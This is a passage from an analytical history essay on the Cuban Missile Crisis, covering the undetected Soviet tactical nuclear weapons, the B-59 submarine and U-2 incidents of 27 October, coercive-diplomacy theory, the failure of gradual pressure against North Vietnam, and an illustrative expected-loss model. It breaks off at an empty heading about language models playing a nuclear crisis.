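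The Lunas also accounted for only 12 of the 98 tactical warheads. Another six were for the Il-28s, which Washington knew could carry nuclear bombs. The other 80 were for FKR cruise missiles, which American analysts never recognised. The analysts had counted about 150 cruise missiles fairly accurately but thought they were all Sopkas, conventional missiles for defending the coast. Coleman thinks the missiles at four working coastal sites were Sopkas and the ones the analysts had first seen in crates were FKRs.

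### Could the Soviet commander fire without Moscow's approval?

In January 1992, at a conference in Havana, Gribkov told former American and Cuban officials that Soviet forces in Cuba had nuclear-armed Lunas in 1962. He said there had been nine warheads, though there had been 12, and he left out the FKRs and bombs because he was not sure what was still secret. McNamara "had to hold on to a table to steady himself", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers*.

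Gribkov also seemed to say that Pliyev could have fired the weapons on his own authority if the Americans invaded. Gribkov had a draft order, dated 8 September 1962, that would have allowed this if Pliyev could not reach Moscow, but Malinovsky never signed it. Mark Kramer, a historian of the Cold War, objected that Soviet commanders were "categorically forbidden" to use the weapons without explicit orders. The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali found that the draft had stayed in a vault in Moscow.

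Gribkov maintained that Malinovsky had given the same authority orally to commanders before they left for Cuba, and other Soviet veterans agreed. This is hard to disprove, but the order that Malinovsky did sign on 8 September does not support it. Under that order, the Soviet government would decide when to use its forces in combat. Pliyev could decide when to use the air defences, but the FKRs needed a signal from the General Staff before striking Guantánamo.

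Moscow's instructions became clearer as the crisis went on. On 22 October Malinovsky told Pliyev to prepare to repel an invasion but excluded Statsenko's missiles and all nuclear warheads. Five days later, Malinovsky's (1962) *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV* (Pliyev's code name) banned the use of nuclear weapons by missiles, FKRs, Lunas or aircraft without orders from Moscow.

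Historians read this telegram differently. The National Security Archive treats it as indirect support for Gribkov, since Moscow would have had little reason to send it if commanders already knew they could not fire. But Malinovsky wrote that he was "categorically" confirming the ban, which suggests it was already in force. He may have been repeating an existing rule at a dangerous moment.

Pliyev therefore almost certainly had no authority to use nuclear weapons from 22 October onwards. Historians have found no written authority from before that date, though he may have believed he had Malinovsky's spoken permission. Commanders on the island needed Moscow's permission to fire a Luna or an FKR, but apparently no code or lock would have stopped them from firing without it. They would still have needed the cooperation of Beloborodov's men, who guarded the warheads. The Council on Foreign Relations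 therefore goes too far in saying that commanders needed neither permission nor launch codes from Moscow.

An invasion could have cut Pliyev off from Moscow. The ban on using the weapons without Moscow's permission would then have depended on officers obeying it, rather than on physical controls, even as American troops were about to capture the weapons. The Archive believes that R-12 crews also needed codes from Moscow.

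### What could an analyst have worked out in October?

Washington could have worked out some of what it missed. The CIA judged it highly unlikely that the Soviet Union would have sent R-12 missiles to Cuba with conventional warheads, so the missiles made sense only if nuclear warheads had arrived or were on their way. American analysts were already telling planners to assume this.

An analyst could have applied the same reasoning to the Lunas after 25 October. Soviet military writers had argued for years that armies would use nuclear weapons on the battlefield, and that such weapons would make landings from the sea very difficult. American tables listed one version of the rocket as purely nuclear. This was enough to make a nuclear defence a serious planning assumption before any landing, though it would not have proved that warheads were in Cuba.

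By 20 October American analysts had found six R-12 sites, two R-14 sites under construction and 24 antiaircraft missile sites. Adding up the crews and guards these sites needed might at least have raised doubts about a total of 8,000 troops. The CIA eventually based its estimate on the known organisation of Soviet units, but it still reached only about half the true number.

The FKRs were much harder to identify. One clue was that the four working coastal sites had only eight to ten missiles each, which left more than 100 of the 150 missiles unexplained. Analysts supposed that the Soviets were planning up to 15 more sites. They were wrong, but the photographs gave them little reason to suspect a second, nuclear type of missile.

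In October, Washington did not know that the *Indigirka* had carried warheads, that warheads were stored at Bejucal, or what Moscow had told Pliyev about using them. An analyst could have warned that an invasion force might face nuclear weapons, but could not have said how many there were or where.

### What would the missing facts have changed?

A limited airstrike on the missile sites in the first week of the crisis was less likely to bring immediate retaliation against an American city than Kennedy had to assume. Until the night of 26 October, every R-12 warhead was at least 110 kilometres from the missiles. Crews whose missiles survived a strike would have had to fetch warheads by road under American air attack before they could fire, and Pliyev would have needed Moscow's approval. If Kennedy's planners had identified the storage site at Bejucal, they might also have destroyed or cut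 off most of the warheads by attacking it.

The same strike would have missed most of the tactical weapons, because no planner knew there were nuclear FKRs and the Lunas were mobile. The Council on Foreign Relations concludes that the Soviets would probably have answered even an attack on the missile sites with a nuclear strike on Guantánamo. That is possible but not well supported. The signed order required a signal from the General Staff, and after 22 October Malinovsky's instructions excluded nuclear weapons from the defence. Moscow might have sent the signal once many Soviet soldiers had died, but there is no evidence that it had decided to.

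An invasion would have been far more dangerous. Moscow had sent these weapons to repel one, and the Presidium had discussed using them against a landing. Judgments of the risk still vary. Gribkov wrote of "an outside possibility" that a Soviet commander might fire without approval. Kristensen and Norris (2012), in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, think an invasion would most likely have led to nuclear attacks on Guantánamo and the landing force. The National Security Archive is even more certain that Soviet forces would have used nuclear weapons.

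The ban of 27 October is good reason to doubt that last judgment, but it does not make the danger remote. The landing was to come a week after the first airstrike, so Moscow would have had time to change its orders, and Pliyev might have lost contact with Moscow. The Council on Foreign Relations says that nuclear weapons would almost certainly have wiped out the American troops. This assumes that most launchers would have survived the bombing, which nobody can know. But Fursenko and Naftali estimate that 12 Lunas could have destroyed any beachhead and that a single FKR could have broken up an aircraft carrier group.

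Taylor estimated 18,500 American casualties in the first ten days of an invasion if neither side used nuclear weapons. He had no basis for estimating losses if the defenders used them, and promised that the United States would reply "in overwhelming nuclear force" against military targets. McNamara said in 1992 that the invasion force would not have carried its own nuclear weapons, though its commander had asked for them. But Norris writes that the plans provided for their use until the Joint Chiefs decided against it on 31 October. In any case, two American carriers within 150 miles of Cuba had about 40 nuclear bombs each.

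On 22 October Kennedy publicly threatened to retaliate for a nuclear missile fired at any country in the hemisphere, but this threat did not clearly cover one fired at American troops on a Cuban beach. Taylor's reply to such an attack would have been limited to military targets, but it would have used nuclear weapons and killed Soviet soldiers.

Knowing all this would probably have made Kennedy more reluctant to invade, but it might not have influenced his military advisers as much. Taylor knew about the Lunas on 2 November and still called the invasion plan "adequate and feasible", provided that nobody used nuclear weapons. McNamara had already told Kennedy on 26 October to expect very heavy casualties, although he did not know about the 98 warheads or the true number of troops.

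Ninety warheads were already ashore when Kennedy chose the quarantine, and the other 68 reached port a day before it took effect. Knowing this would also have removed Ball's argument that a blockade might keep the missiles harmless if no warheads had arrived. Norris thinks the Soviets may have intended to send another 20, but he found no record of a third ship carrying warheads. Historians therefore cannot identify any warhead that the quarantine stopped. The better argument for the quarantine was that it delayed an American landing that could have begun a nuclear war, and the hidden weapons made that argument much stronger than Kennedy knew.

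## How did waiting create its own danger of war?

Delaying an invasion kept American troops away from the nuclear weapons on the island, but it left armed forces facing each other at sea and in the air for days, often out of touch with their leaders. On 27 October, with no order from Kennedy or Khrushchev, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American plane without asking Moscow, a second American plane strayed over Siberia, Cuban gunners fired on low-flying pilots, and the captain of a Soviet submarine may have ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo.

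Some dangers shrank during the week, especially the risk of a fight over the missile ships, which had turned back, but others grew. On 22 October Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, refused to let alert aircraft in Europe carry hydrogen bombs, but the Joint Chiefs appealed, and Kennedy authorised it three days later, according to the National Security Archive. By the evening of 26 October the Navy had nine unresolved submarine contacts in the Atlantic. As it continued to pursue them, their crews had less and less air and battery power left.

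### The submarines were already there

On 21 October Admiral Anderson told Kennedy that Soviet submarines could not reach the area in less than 10 to 14 days, according to the JFK Library. But four diesel submarines, B-4, B-36, B-59 and B-130, had already left the Soviet Arctic on 1 October to set up a base at Mariel. According to *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea* (Drent, 2003), B-4 passed the eastern end of Cuba on 20 October and was less than a day from Mariel when Moscow diverted it to a patrol area. On 22 October McCone gave Kennedy a better estimate, that four submarines could reach Cuba within a week.

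Each submarine carried one torpedo with a nuclear warhead of about 15 kilotons, roughly the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The Americans did not know about these torpedoes or the two nuclear torpedoes on a fifth submarine, B-75. According to *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002), B-75's captain had orders to defend Soviet transport ships with any weapons if the Americans attacked them. Moscow recalled B-75 after Kennedy announced the quarantine.

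It is unclear when the other captains were allowed to use their nuclear torpedoes. Drent compares two books based on interviews with Soviet submariners. The Russian journalist Aleksandr Mozgovoi wrote that a captain needed a special order from the defence minister. Peter Huchthausen, a retired American naval officer, wrote that admirals had told the captains to fire if the Americans attacked, but he presented this in imagined dialogue, and Drent finds his account less credible. The National Security Archive (2012) nevertheless says that captains had oral instructions to use the weapon if an American attack pierced the hull.

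Vasili Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, was aboard B-59. In *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, a 1997 talk in Moscow, he quoted a written rule, covering only conventional torpedoes, that let captains fire without orders if they came under armed attack. So even if the nuclear torpedo was off limits, a captain who mistook an American signal for an attack could have started a battle.

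### Signals that sounded like an attack

Kennedy recognised this danger early. On 23 October he telephoned the Pentagon to forbid depth-charge attacks on submarines. After speaking to McNamara, he allowed "noise type" attacks with practice charges, which were about as powerful as hand grenades and unlikely to damage a hull. An American ship would drop four or five, and a submarine crew that heard them was supposed to surface and head east.

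Kennedy was still uneasy when the ExComm discussed the plan the next morning. "We don't want to have the first thing we attack as a Russian submarine," he said, according to the National Security Archive's chronology. McNamara thought it would be dangerous to delay an attack on a submarine near American ships, and proposed to drive it away by "the pressure of potential destruction". Robert Kennedy noted that his brother was most worried during these few minutes.

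The State Department sent the procedure to Moscow, but accounts differ on whether it reached the submarines. Huchthausen reported that Moscow broadcast it on 25 October, and Drent accepts that B-59's captain had received it. In later interviews, the submarine commanders said they never got the message. They could easily have missed it, because Moscow sent its daily broadcast at 4 p.m. western Atlantic time and a captain had to come near the surface in daylight to receive it. At least one captain asked unsuccessfully for a later time.

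Kennedy had approved a harmless signal, but the sailors who used it made it more frightening, and a captain who knew the procedure could still have doubted what he was hearing. John Peterson, a retired officer from one of the American destroyers, acknowledged at a conference in Havana in 2002 that the charges might have sounded very different below. He said frustrated sailors had put grenades inside toilet-paper tubes so that the cardboard would delay the explosion until the grenades had sunk close to the submarine.

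### What happened aboard B-59?

An American patrol plane sighted B-59 on the surface southwest of Bermuda on 25 October. Early on 27 October, aircraft from the carrier *Randolph* found it again, and for about 18 hours planes, helicopters and then destroyers kept it underwater. The *Beale* dropped practice charges at 4:59 p.m., and the *Cony* dropped five hand grenades half an hour later. Robert Kennedy met Dobrynin while the destroyers were still keeping B-59 underwater. It surfaced at about 8:50 p.m. with its batteries nearly flat.

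The best-known account comes from Vadim Orlov, who led a radio-intercept team on board. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, he described temperatures of 45 to 50°C in the compartments and men fainting one after another. After an unusually strong explosion, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, who had failed to contact the General Staff, ordered an officer to ready the nuclear torpedo. He shouted, "Maybe the war has already started up there," but then controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

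Arkhipov described a different dangerous moment, after the submarine had surfaced. American planes flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, where he and Savitsky, the captain, were standing, and one blinded them with searchlights and then appeared to open fire. If Savitsky had immediately ordered a dive, Arkhipov said, nobody aboard would have stopped to ask whether the plane was shooting at them or past them. But he said Savitsky was too dazzled to give any order, and by the time the captain could see again, it was clear the submarine was not under attack.

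Ryurik Ketov, who commanded B-4 and was not present, later said that Savitsky ordered an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. In his account, a signals officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway, and Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back. The National Security Archive (2022) accepts this account and says that the order never reached the torpedo officer.

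Two officers who were inside B-59, the torpedo officer Anatoly Leonenko and the navigator Viktor Mikhailov, agreed with Orlov that an order to prepare the torpedo was given while the submarine was underwater, according to Peace News's summary of a book by the historian Serhii Plokhy. Leonenko also described a second order after the submarine surfaced. Both scares may have happened, and later storytellers may have merged them into one.

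An American witness supports the second. Gary Slaughter, who was signalling to B-59 from the *Cony*, recalled in Task & Purpose's *A Soviet Nuclear Torpedo, An American Destroyer, And The Cuban Missile Crisis* that a Navy plane dropped blinding flares to take photographs. The submarine swung round to point its forward torpedo tubes at his ship. His captain told him to apologise by signal lamp, and B-59 turned away.

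Flares may explain the gunfire that the Soviet officers remembered. Drent doubts a claim that the *Randolph*'s Tracker aircraft fired machine guns, because the planes carried none. American memories are unreliable too. Slaughter recalled sending bread and cigarettes across to the submarine, which Drent thinks is almost certainly untrue.

The destroyers' logs establish the pursuit, the charges and the time of surfacing, but the evidence for an order about the nuclear torpedo comes from memories that became public only in 1995 or later. Burr and Blanton report that the other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given the order Orlov described. Arkhipov never mentioned the torpedo's readiness or his own part in the matter, but he was angry that the story had come out and wanted to defend the Soviet navy's reputation, so his silence is weak evidence that nothing happened.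 Savitsky probably called for the torpedo at least once, but how close the crew came to launching it is much less certain.

Arkhipov's role has grown as the story has been retold. According to *40 Years After Missile Crisis, Players Swap Stories in Cuba*, Orlov said at the Havana conference that a nuclear attack came within one word of happening, because three officers had to approve a launch and "two wanted to shoot, the third said no". But Orlov's published account describes no vote and credits Savitsky with restraining himself. A three-officer rule would also be hard to reconcile with Mozgovoi's claim that only the defence minister could authorise the weapon. Arkhipov probably helped to calm Savitsky, but calling Arkhipov the man who saved the world assumes that Savitsky would otherwise have fired and that a nuclear war would have followed.

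Savitsky also had a practical reason not to fire. Drent puts the *Randolph* about 13 miles away during the hunt, just beyond the torpedo's 19-kilometre range. The destroyers were much closer, but a nuclear explosion near them would probably have sunk B-59 as well.

The hunt for the other submarines continued after Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to withdraw the missiles. On 30 October sonar operators on the destroyer *Blandy* mistook decoys from the submarine B-130 for torpedoes, and the destroyer's captain prepared to fire. Huchthausen wrote that B-130's captain, Nikolai Shumkov, ordered his own torpedoes prepared, including the nuclear one, to impress a political officer. A security officer told him he could not arm the nuclear torpedo without permission from headquarters. Shumkov then told his subordinates he had never meant to use it, "because we would go up with it if we did".

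### The incidents in the air

Kennedy's policy required reconnaissance flights, since the ExComm needed photographs to follow work on the missile sites. Rudolf Anderson was flying one of these missions in a U-2 over eastern Cuba on 27 October. General Pliyev could use his air defences without asking Moscow, and when two of his deputies, Stepan Grechko and Leonid Garbuz, could not reach him, they ordered the U-2 shot down. Malinovsky later told Pliyev that his forces had been too hasty. American eavesdroppers had tracked the activation of Soviet air defences before the shootdown, according to the National Security Archive's *The Shootdown of Major Anderson* (2008).

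The Cuban guns were a separate problem, because Moscow did not control them. Cuban crews opened fire on low-level reconnaissance planes that day on Castro's orders, as the National Security Archive notes. Even if Khrushchev had kept every Soviet missile crew from firing, the Cubans might still have killed an American pilot. Kennedy's decision to fly more of these missions had given the Cuban gunners more targets.

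In Dobbs's account, Captain Charles Maultsby had left Alaska in a U-2 for the North Pole to collect traces of Soviet nuclear tests, a mission unrelated to Cuba, but he lost his way and flew over Siberia. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters took off from Alaska to protect him. Because of the worldwide alert, the American fighters carried air-to-air missiles with nuclear warheads. Maultsby ran out of fuel and glided back to Alaska before the two groups of fighters met.

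Kennedy responded that there is "always some SOB who doesn't get the word" (National Security Archive, 2022). But the Air Force had not disobeyed him, because nobody had thought to cancel a routine flight that had become dangerous. In his letter of 28 October, Khrushchev complained that Soviet forces could easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber, but he still announced the withdrawal of the missiles.

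### Why did Kennedy withhold the reprisal?

News of the missing U-2 led Navy officers to discuss plans for "discriminatory retaliation" against antiaircraft sites, but Kennedy postponed the attack to give Khrushchev time to answer the offer Kennedy was sending that evening. He was prepared to strike the sites if anyone fired on American planes again. His brother's memoir quotes him saying "it isn't the first step that concerns me", but the fourth and fifth steps that each side might take in reply.

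There was also some doubt about why the plane had gone down. On 28 October American analysts still listed two possible causes, a missile from the site at Banes or the pilot's loss of oxygen, though they thought a missile more likely, according to the Office of the Historian. Kennedy's advisers mostly assumed that the Soviets had shot the plane down, so this doubt was probably a secondary reason for waiting.

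The delay mattered more than Kennedy could have known. An attack on the site would have killed Soviet soldiers in response to a shot Khrushchev had not ordered, and put pressure on him to retaliate just as he was deciding whether to settle. But Kennedy could not have held back indefinitely, because the flights had to continue and the ExComm had already discussed escorting them with fighters.

The table separates the leaders' decisions on each incident from what others did without consulting them.

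| Incident on 27 October | What leaders had ordered | What others did without them | What stopped it from growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit of B-59 | Kennedy allowed practice charges, and Moscow kept the submarines on patrol | American crews held it underwater for hours, and Savitsky may have called for the nuclear torpedo | Savitsky surfaced, and officers on both sides recognised the signals |
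| U-2 shot down over Cuba | Kennedy continued the flights, and Malinovsky left air defence to Pliyev | Pliyev's deputies ordered the shot | Kennedy postponed the reprisal |
| U-2 over Siberia | Kennedy's government had raised the worldwide alert | The Air Force flew a routine mission and armed fighters with nuclear missiles | The fighters never met, and Khrushchev only protested |
| Cuban fire on low-level flights | Kennedy ordered the flights, and Castro ordered the firing | Local gunners decided when to shoot | The pilots got home, and Kennedy did not retaliate |

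### Luck or restraint?

Historians who stress luck point to the middle of this table, where people far from either capital made the decisions. *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines* (Savranskaya, 2005) concludes that poor communications and failing equipment might more than once have led Soviet commanders to consider using nuclear weapons. Savranskaya argues that a chain of accidents at sea could have started a nuclear war. The National Security Archive describes Dobbs's book as a study of "government by exhaustion", in which tired leaders tried to control forces they had helped unleash.

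George, who wrote before the submarine story was public, gave Kennedy more credit for seeing that the crisis was becoming harder to control and for hurrying to end it. The Pentagon records support part of this. Kennedy ordered that the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy not be fired even if the Soviets attacked them. At 7 a.m. on 27 October, McNamara told the Navy to keep away from the tanker *Groznyy* because the situation was so tense.

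The same records also show that this control was incomplete. Officials had postponed a satellite launch planned for 24 October because the rocket would head towards the Soviet Union at a sensitive moment, but it went up on 27 October, the most dangerous day of the crisis. Navy officers also noted a report that day of an unidentified swimmer trying to fix a mine to a ship in a Cuban harbour, which suggests that sabotage against Cuba was continuing.

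Burr and Blanton credit "cool heads, professionalism, and some amount of luck". This is the most convincing explanation, partly because some of the apparent luck was discipline. The security officer on B-130 knew that he needed permission to arm the torpedo, and Savitsky surfaced when he had no other safe choice. Orlov thought an accident caused by exhausted men and failing machines was more likely than an unauthorised launch, and restraint in Washington and Moscow could do little to prevent such an accident.

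The disagreement matters most when judging what would have happened after a nuclear explosion at sea. Burr and Blanton believe that the United States would have replied with nuclear weapons, and McNamara said in Havana that the fighting could easily have grown into a full nuclear exchange. Kennedy did not retaliate when the U-2 was shot down, which offers some hope that he would have looked for another response. But that attack killed one pilot, and he would have faced much stronger pressure to retaliate if the Soviets had destroyed a warship and its crew.

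### Why can nobody give the odds?

Kennedy later told Sorensen that the chance of the Soviets going to war had seemed to him between one in three and even. His estimate is good evidence of how frightened he was, but a poor measure of the risk. He did not know about the nuclear torpedoes, which made war more likely than he thought, and he could not know that Khrushchev had been considering withdrawal since 25 October, which made it less likely.

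The peaceful outcome is also weak evidence about how likely war was. Peace had a 67 per cent chance if the risk of war was one in three, and a 99.9 per cent chance if the risk was one in a thousand. The second figure is only about one and a half times the first, a difference far too small to choose between the two estimates.

For B-59 to start a nuclear war, Savitsky would have had to insist on firing, his crew to launch a working torpedo, the Americans to reply with nuclear weapons, and both leaders to fail to stop the fighting. If each step had an even chance once the previous one had happened, the overall risk was about 6 per cent, but if each had a one in ten chance, it was one in 10,000. The surviving evidence does not show which figure is closer, so breaking the danger into steps does not establish how large it was.

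Adding up the day's incidents would be just as unreliable, because they were not independent. An attack on the antiaircraft site at Banes would have made Khrushchev more likely to read the flight over Siberia as preparation for war, and news of fighting in Cuba might have changed how Savitsky interpreted the explosions around him. Historians' list of incidents is also incomplete. The submarine officers left the B-59 scare out of the report they drafted in December 1962, and it stayed secret for more than 30 years.

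## When is a graduated response better than an immediate strike?

A graduated response is better when an immediate strike would have severe consequences, the opponent might well accept a settlement, and a later strike would not be much worse than an immediate one. By 20 October 1962 Kennedy had good reason to think a strike would have severe consequences and some reason to expect a settlement, but he could only hope that he could still bomb the sites a week later. Two years later American officials tried gradual pressure on North Vietnam, where a settlement was far less likely, and it failed.

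George's chapter on the Cuban crisis appears in George, Hall and Simons's *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy* (1971), which compares the crisis with Laos in 1961 and North Vietnam in 1965. The second edition, by George and Simons, added four more cases, including American pressure on Japan in 1941, which backfired, and the threats against Iraq in 1990–91, which ended in war. Seven American cases cannot give a success rate. According to Levy, in *Deterrence & Coercive Diplomacy*, George did not think a universal theory was feasible and looked for conditions that made success more or less likely.

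### Four conditions for coercive diplomacy

The demand should be limited. George and Simons distinguish between persuading an opponent to stop short of a goal, to undo something already done, and to change its government, and they expect more resistance as the demand grows. Kennedy asked Khrushchev to undo the deployment but did not demand Castro's removal. George and colleagues think Kennedy was determined enough to get the missiles out but would not have accepted the sacrifices and risks of removing Castro. The opponent must also be able to comply. Khrushchev could order his missile crews home, but he could not make Castro admit inspectors, and that part of the settlement collapsed.

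The opponent has to believe that refusing will bring something worse. A small action can be enough to show this. In April 1961 Kennedy ordered American "civilian advisers" in Laos to put on their uniforms. George and Simons give this as an example of a minor step that can have a large effect if the opponent expects more to follow.

Robert Art, a political scientist, set a stricter test at an event reported by the United States Institute of Peace (USIP). He said leaders should not try coercive diplomacy "unless you're prepared to go to war if it fails". His advice is sensible, because a leader whose threat fails must either carry it out or retreat in public, and a weaker state with more at stake may be willing to defy the threat. A bluff can still work, since an opponent responds to what it believes, and Kennedy himself may not have known whether he would attack.

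The opponent also needs a reason to decide soon. Kennedy did not set a time limit until 27 October. George and colleagues explain that leaders hesitate to set one because the opponent may think it is a bluff or may escalate first. Careful crisis management also means slowing events down so that the opponent can think, but the opponent can use that time to finish its weapons or demand more.

How quickly to escalate is a separate question from whether to set a deadline. Officials argued about fast and slow escalation in 1962 and again over Vietnam. A government can escalate in large steps without saying when the opponent must comply, or start slowly and finish with an ultimatum, as Kennedy did.

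Finally, the opponent needs an acceptable way out. The threat and any concessions together have to outweigh the opponent's reasons for refusing. If the threat alone is too weak, the government making it must also offer something. Offering a concession before the opponent takes the threat seriously will probably encourage the opponent to ask for more. An offer made after heavy fighting may come too late, because the fighting has hardened the opponent's resolve.

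Coercive diplomacy is also more likely to work when the side making the threat cares more about the outcome than its opponent does, according to Literal's summary of George's *Forceful Persuasion*. This is hard to judge in advance, since each government knows its own reasons much better than the other's.

### Schelling on compellence and shared risk

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied bargaining under the threat of nuclear war, called this kind of pressure "compellence" in *Arms and Influence* (1966). George and Simons avoid the word because it also covers blackmail and suggests relying mainly on threats. Schelling explained that compelling is harder than deterring because a government that wants to deter can announce a threat and act only if the opponent moves, while one that wants to compel usually has to start something itself and keep it going until the opponent acts.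 It also has to give the opponent enough time to comply, but not so much that the opponent can put it off.

Schelling also explained how a threat of nuclear war could be believable when carrying it out would be suicidal. Without threatening to start a war deliberately, a leader can take a step that makes an accidental one somewhat more likely and leave the opponent to decide whether to let the danger continue. Schelling compared the brink of war to a slope on which people might slip, rather than a cliff edge from which they would have to jump. Two climbers roped together can frighten each other by moving further down, even if neither would ever jump.

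On this view, the quarantine was persuasive partly because it was risky. Khrushchev could doubt that Kennedy would order an attack and still fear that a clash at sea or over Cuba would lead to one. A leader who removed all danger from a confrontation would therefore also remove much of the pressure on the opponent.

Schelling's argument works only for dangers that the opponent can see. Khrushchev knew that his submarines carried nuclear torpedoes, but he could not have known on 27 October that B-59's captain might be calling for one. That danger could have started a war without first giving him any reason to settle. Much of the risk on that day, the worst of the crisis, was hidden in the same way.

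### Why did gradual pressure fail against North Vietnam?

In 1964 North Vietnam was guiding and supplying an insurgency in South Vietnam, and Washington wanted it to stop and to withdraw the people it had sent. American officials began with threats, then turned to bombing, which they increased in stages. *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam* (Ellsberg, 1970) compares this failure with the success in Cuba. Daniel Ellsberg had taken part in American policymaking on both.

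The policies for Cuba and Vietnam sounded alike. In 1962 McNamara recommended the blockade as limited pressure that Kennedy could increase if necessary. In 1964 John McNaughton, one of McNamara's officials, proposed a "progressive squeeze-and-talk" in Vietnam, a series of military moves that the president could speed up, slow down or stop. The Joint Chiefs preferred a large initial attack in both cases. Ellsberg noticed the resemblance only when he reread Robert Kennedy's memoir, after the journalist Henry Brandon suggested that officials had taken their approach to Vietnam from Cuba.

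Ellsberg doubted that officials were applying Schelling's theories. Two presidential advisers had proposed coercing North Vietnam as early as 1961, and he thought the theorists were writing down assumptions that officials already shared. But Schelling did approve of an early use of the method, calling the American air raids of August 1964, which followed reported attacks on American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin, "an expressive bit of repartee". Herman Kahn, another leading nuclear strategist, feared that Cuba and Tonkin had made some officials overconfident about their ability to control a crisis.

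The biggest difference between Cuba and Vietnam was what the United States was asking for. Khrushchev could give up the missiles without endangering his government or his country. North Vietnam's leaders were fighting to unite Vietnam under their rule, so they had much more reason to refuse. Many American officials thought the United States had more at stake in Vietnam than its opponent did, as it had in Cuba, but Ellsberg says flatly that they were mistaken.

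Ellsberg used the idea of a "critical risk" to explain why it matters how much an opponent would lose by complying. An opponent's critical risk is how likely it must think punishment is before it prefers to comply. Suppose, for illustration, that an opponent that refuses loses 100 if it is punished and nothing if it isn't. If it would lose 20 by complying, it should give in once it puts the chance of punishment above 20 per cent, but if it would lose 80, it should hold out until the chance passes 80 per cent. A concession that reduces the loss from complying from 20 to 10 halves the critical risk, so a less believable threat will be enough.

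A government making a threat must raise the risk its opponent perceives above the critical risk. Ellsberg writes that in Vietnam the critical risk was much higher than in Cuba, the perceived risk was much lower, and Washington could do little to change either.

The next step was less convincing in Vietnam than in Cuba. American officials believed that an airstrike on Cuba could quickly destroy the missiles, although it would probably have missed many of them. Bombing North Vietnam could not directly remove the fighters and organisers already in the South. Ellsberg writes that the early missions of February 1965 did so little damage that McNamara kept the results out of public reports.

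Public support was easier to sustain for Kennedy's response to the missiles than for the war in Vietnam. Americans could see the missiles as a direct threat to their lives, and Soviet deception made the threat look worse. Congress, the press and the allies largely supported Kennedy in the week after his speech. Ellsberg thinks this support gave Khrushchev little temptation to hold out in the hope that it would fade. He adds that if the public had not thought the risk of war worth taking, Kennedy would have needed a very good justification for imposing it on them.

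Ellsberg thought the Joint Chiefs' plan to strike hard at the start in Vietnam would have worked no better than gradual bombing, although Vietnam is sometimes used as an argument for such strikes. Faster bombing would have made refusal more painful without making the demand much easier to accept. His comparison cannot show which missing condition mattered most, because the cases differed in so many ways. But the size of the demand is the most convincing explanation, since it also accounts for why threats alone had so little chance and why officials turned to bombing.

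### A simple model of the choice

The following illustrative model uses invented numbers. It compares striking now with pressuring the opponent first and striking later if no settlement comes.

Let C be the expected loss from striking now, and D the extra loss from striking later. Waiting adds an expected loss of A, whatever the outcome, from risks such as an accidental clash. It ends either in a settlement, with probability p and loss G, or in a later strike. The expected loss from waiting is therefore A + pG + (1 − p)(C + D).

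Waiting is better when this is less than C, which simplifies to:

p(C − G) > A + (1 − p)D

The left side is what a government can expect to save by settling instead of striking. The right side is what it can expect to lose by waiting. Solving for p gives the lowest chance of settlement at which the two choices are equally good:

p = (A + D) / (C − G + D)

| Case | C | D | A | G | Waiting is better if p exceeds |
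|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 30 | 10 | 5 | 0.32 |
| An immediate strike is much costlier | 300 | 30 | 10 | 5 | 0.12 |
| A delayed strike is much costlier | 100 | 200 | 10 | 5 | 0.71 |
| Both the strike and the waiting are more dangerous | 300 | 30 | 100 | 5 | 0.40 |

In the starting case, waiting makes sense even if a settlement is less likely than not. Striking now has an expected loss of 100, and waiting adds 10 for its risks, whatever the outcome. A settlement then reduces the loss by 95, while a failed attempt increases it by 30. At an even chance of settlement, waiting has an expected loss of 77.5.

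Raising C to 300 lowers the threshold to about 0.12. A higher C makes a later strike worse too, but the government may never have to carry it out. The tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba that Washington had missed raised C.

Raising D to 200, with C back at 100, lifts the threshold to about 0.71. A failed negotiation then leaves the government with a strike that carries a loss of 300, so it should wait only if it is fairly confident of a settlement. This is the strongest argument for acting before a deadline, and it would have applied to Cuba more clearly in September than on 20 October.

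The last case shows that hidden weapons do not always favour waiting. Some of the weapons Washington had missed were on submarines that the Navy was chasing, so they made both waiting and striking more dangerous. With C at 300 and A at 100, the threshold is 0.40, higher than in the starting case. If A is greater than C − G, waiting is worse than striking even if a settlement is certain.

The model treats p as fixed, but how a government waits can change it. Suppose p starts at 0.3, just too low to justify waiting. A deadline might raise p to 0.5 but also raise A from 10 to 30, because both sides would be more on edge. The expected cost of waiting would then fall from 102.5 to 97.5, slightly below the cost of striking now. This example illustrates Schelling's argument, which works only if the added danger makes the opponent more willing to settle.

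It also assumes that a government must strike if negotiations fail. Kennedy could have banned fuel shipments, publicly offered to trade missiles or accepted the missiles in Cuba, and any of these might have done less harm than a strike. Leaving out these options makes waiting look worse than it was.

D can even be negative. By 27 October Kennedy had more aircraft ready and the support of the OAS, and Ellsberg thinks Kennedy's ultimatum was far more credible than it would have been a week earlier. But Soviet crews were also hiding equipment and improving their air defences. Nobody in Washington knew whether the delay had made a strike easier or harder overall.

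An expected loss of 100 might mean a certain loss of 100 or a 1 per cent chance of losing 10,000. The two are equal in the model, but a leader facing a small chance of nuclear war may reasonably refuse to treat them as equal. Nobody could give reliable odds in October 1962, so the model is more useful for finding what a disagreement is about than for settling it. Acheson, for example, thought p was tiny and D very large, while McNamara worried most about C.

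### What happened when language models played a nuclear crisis?

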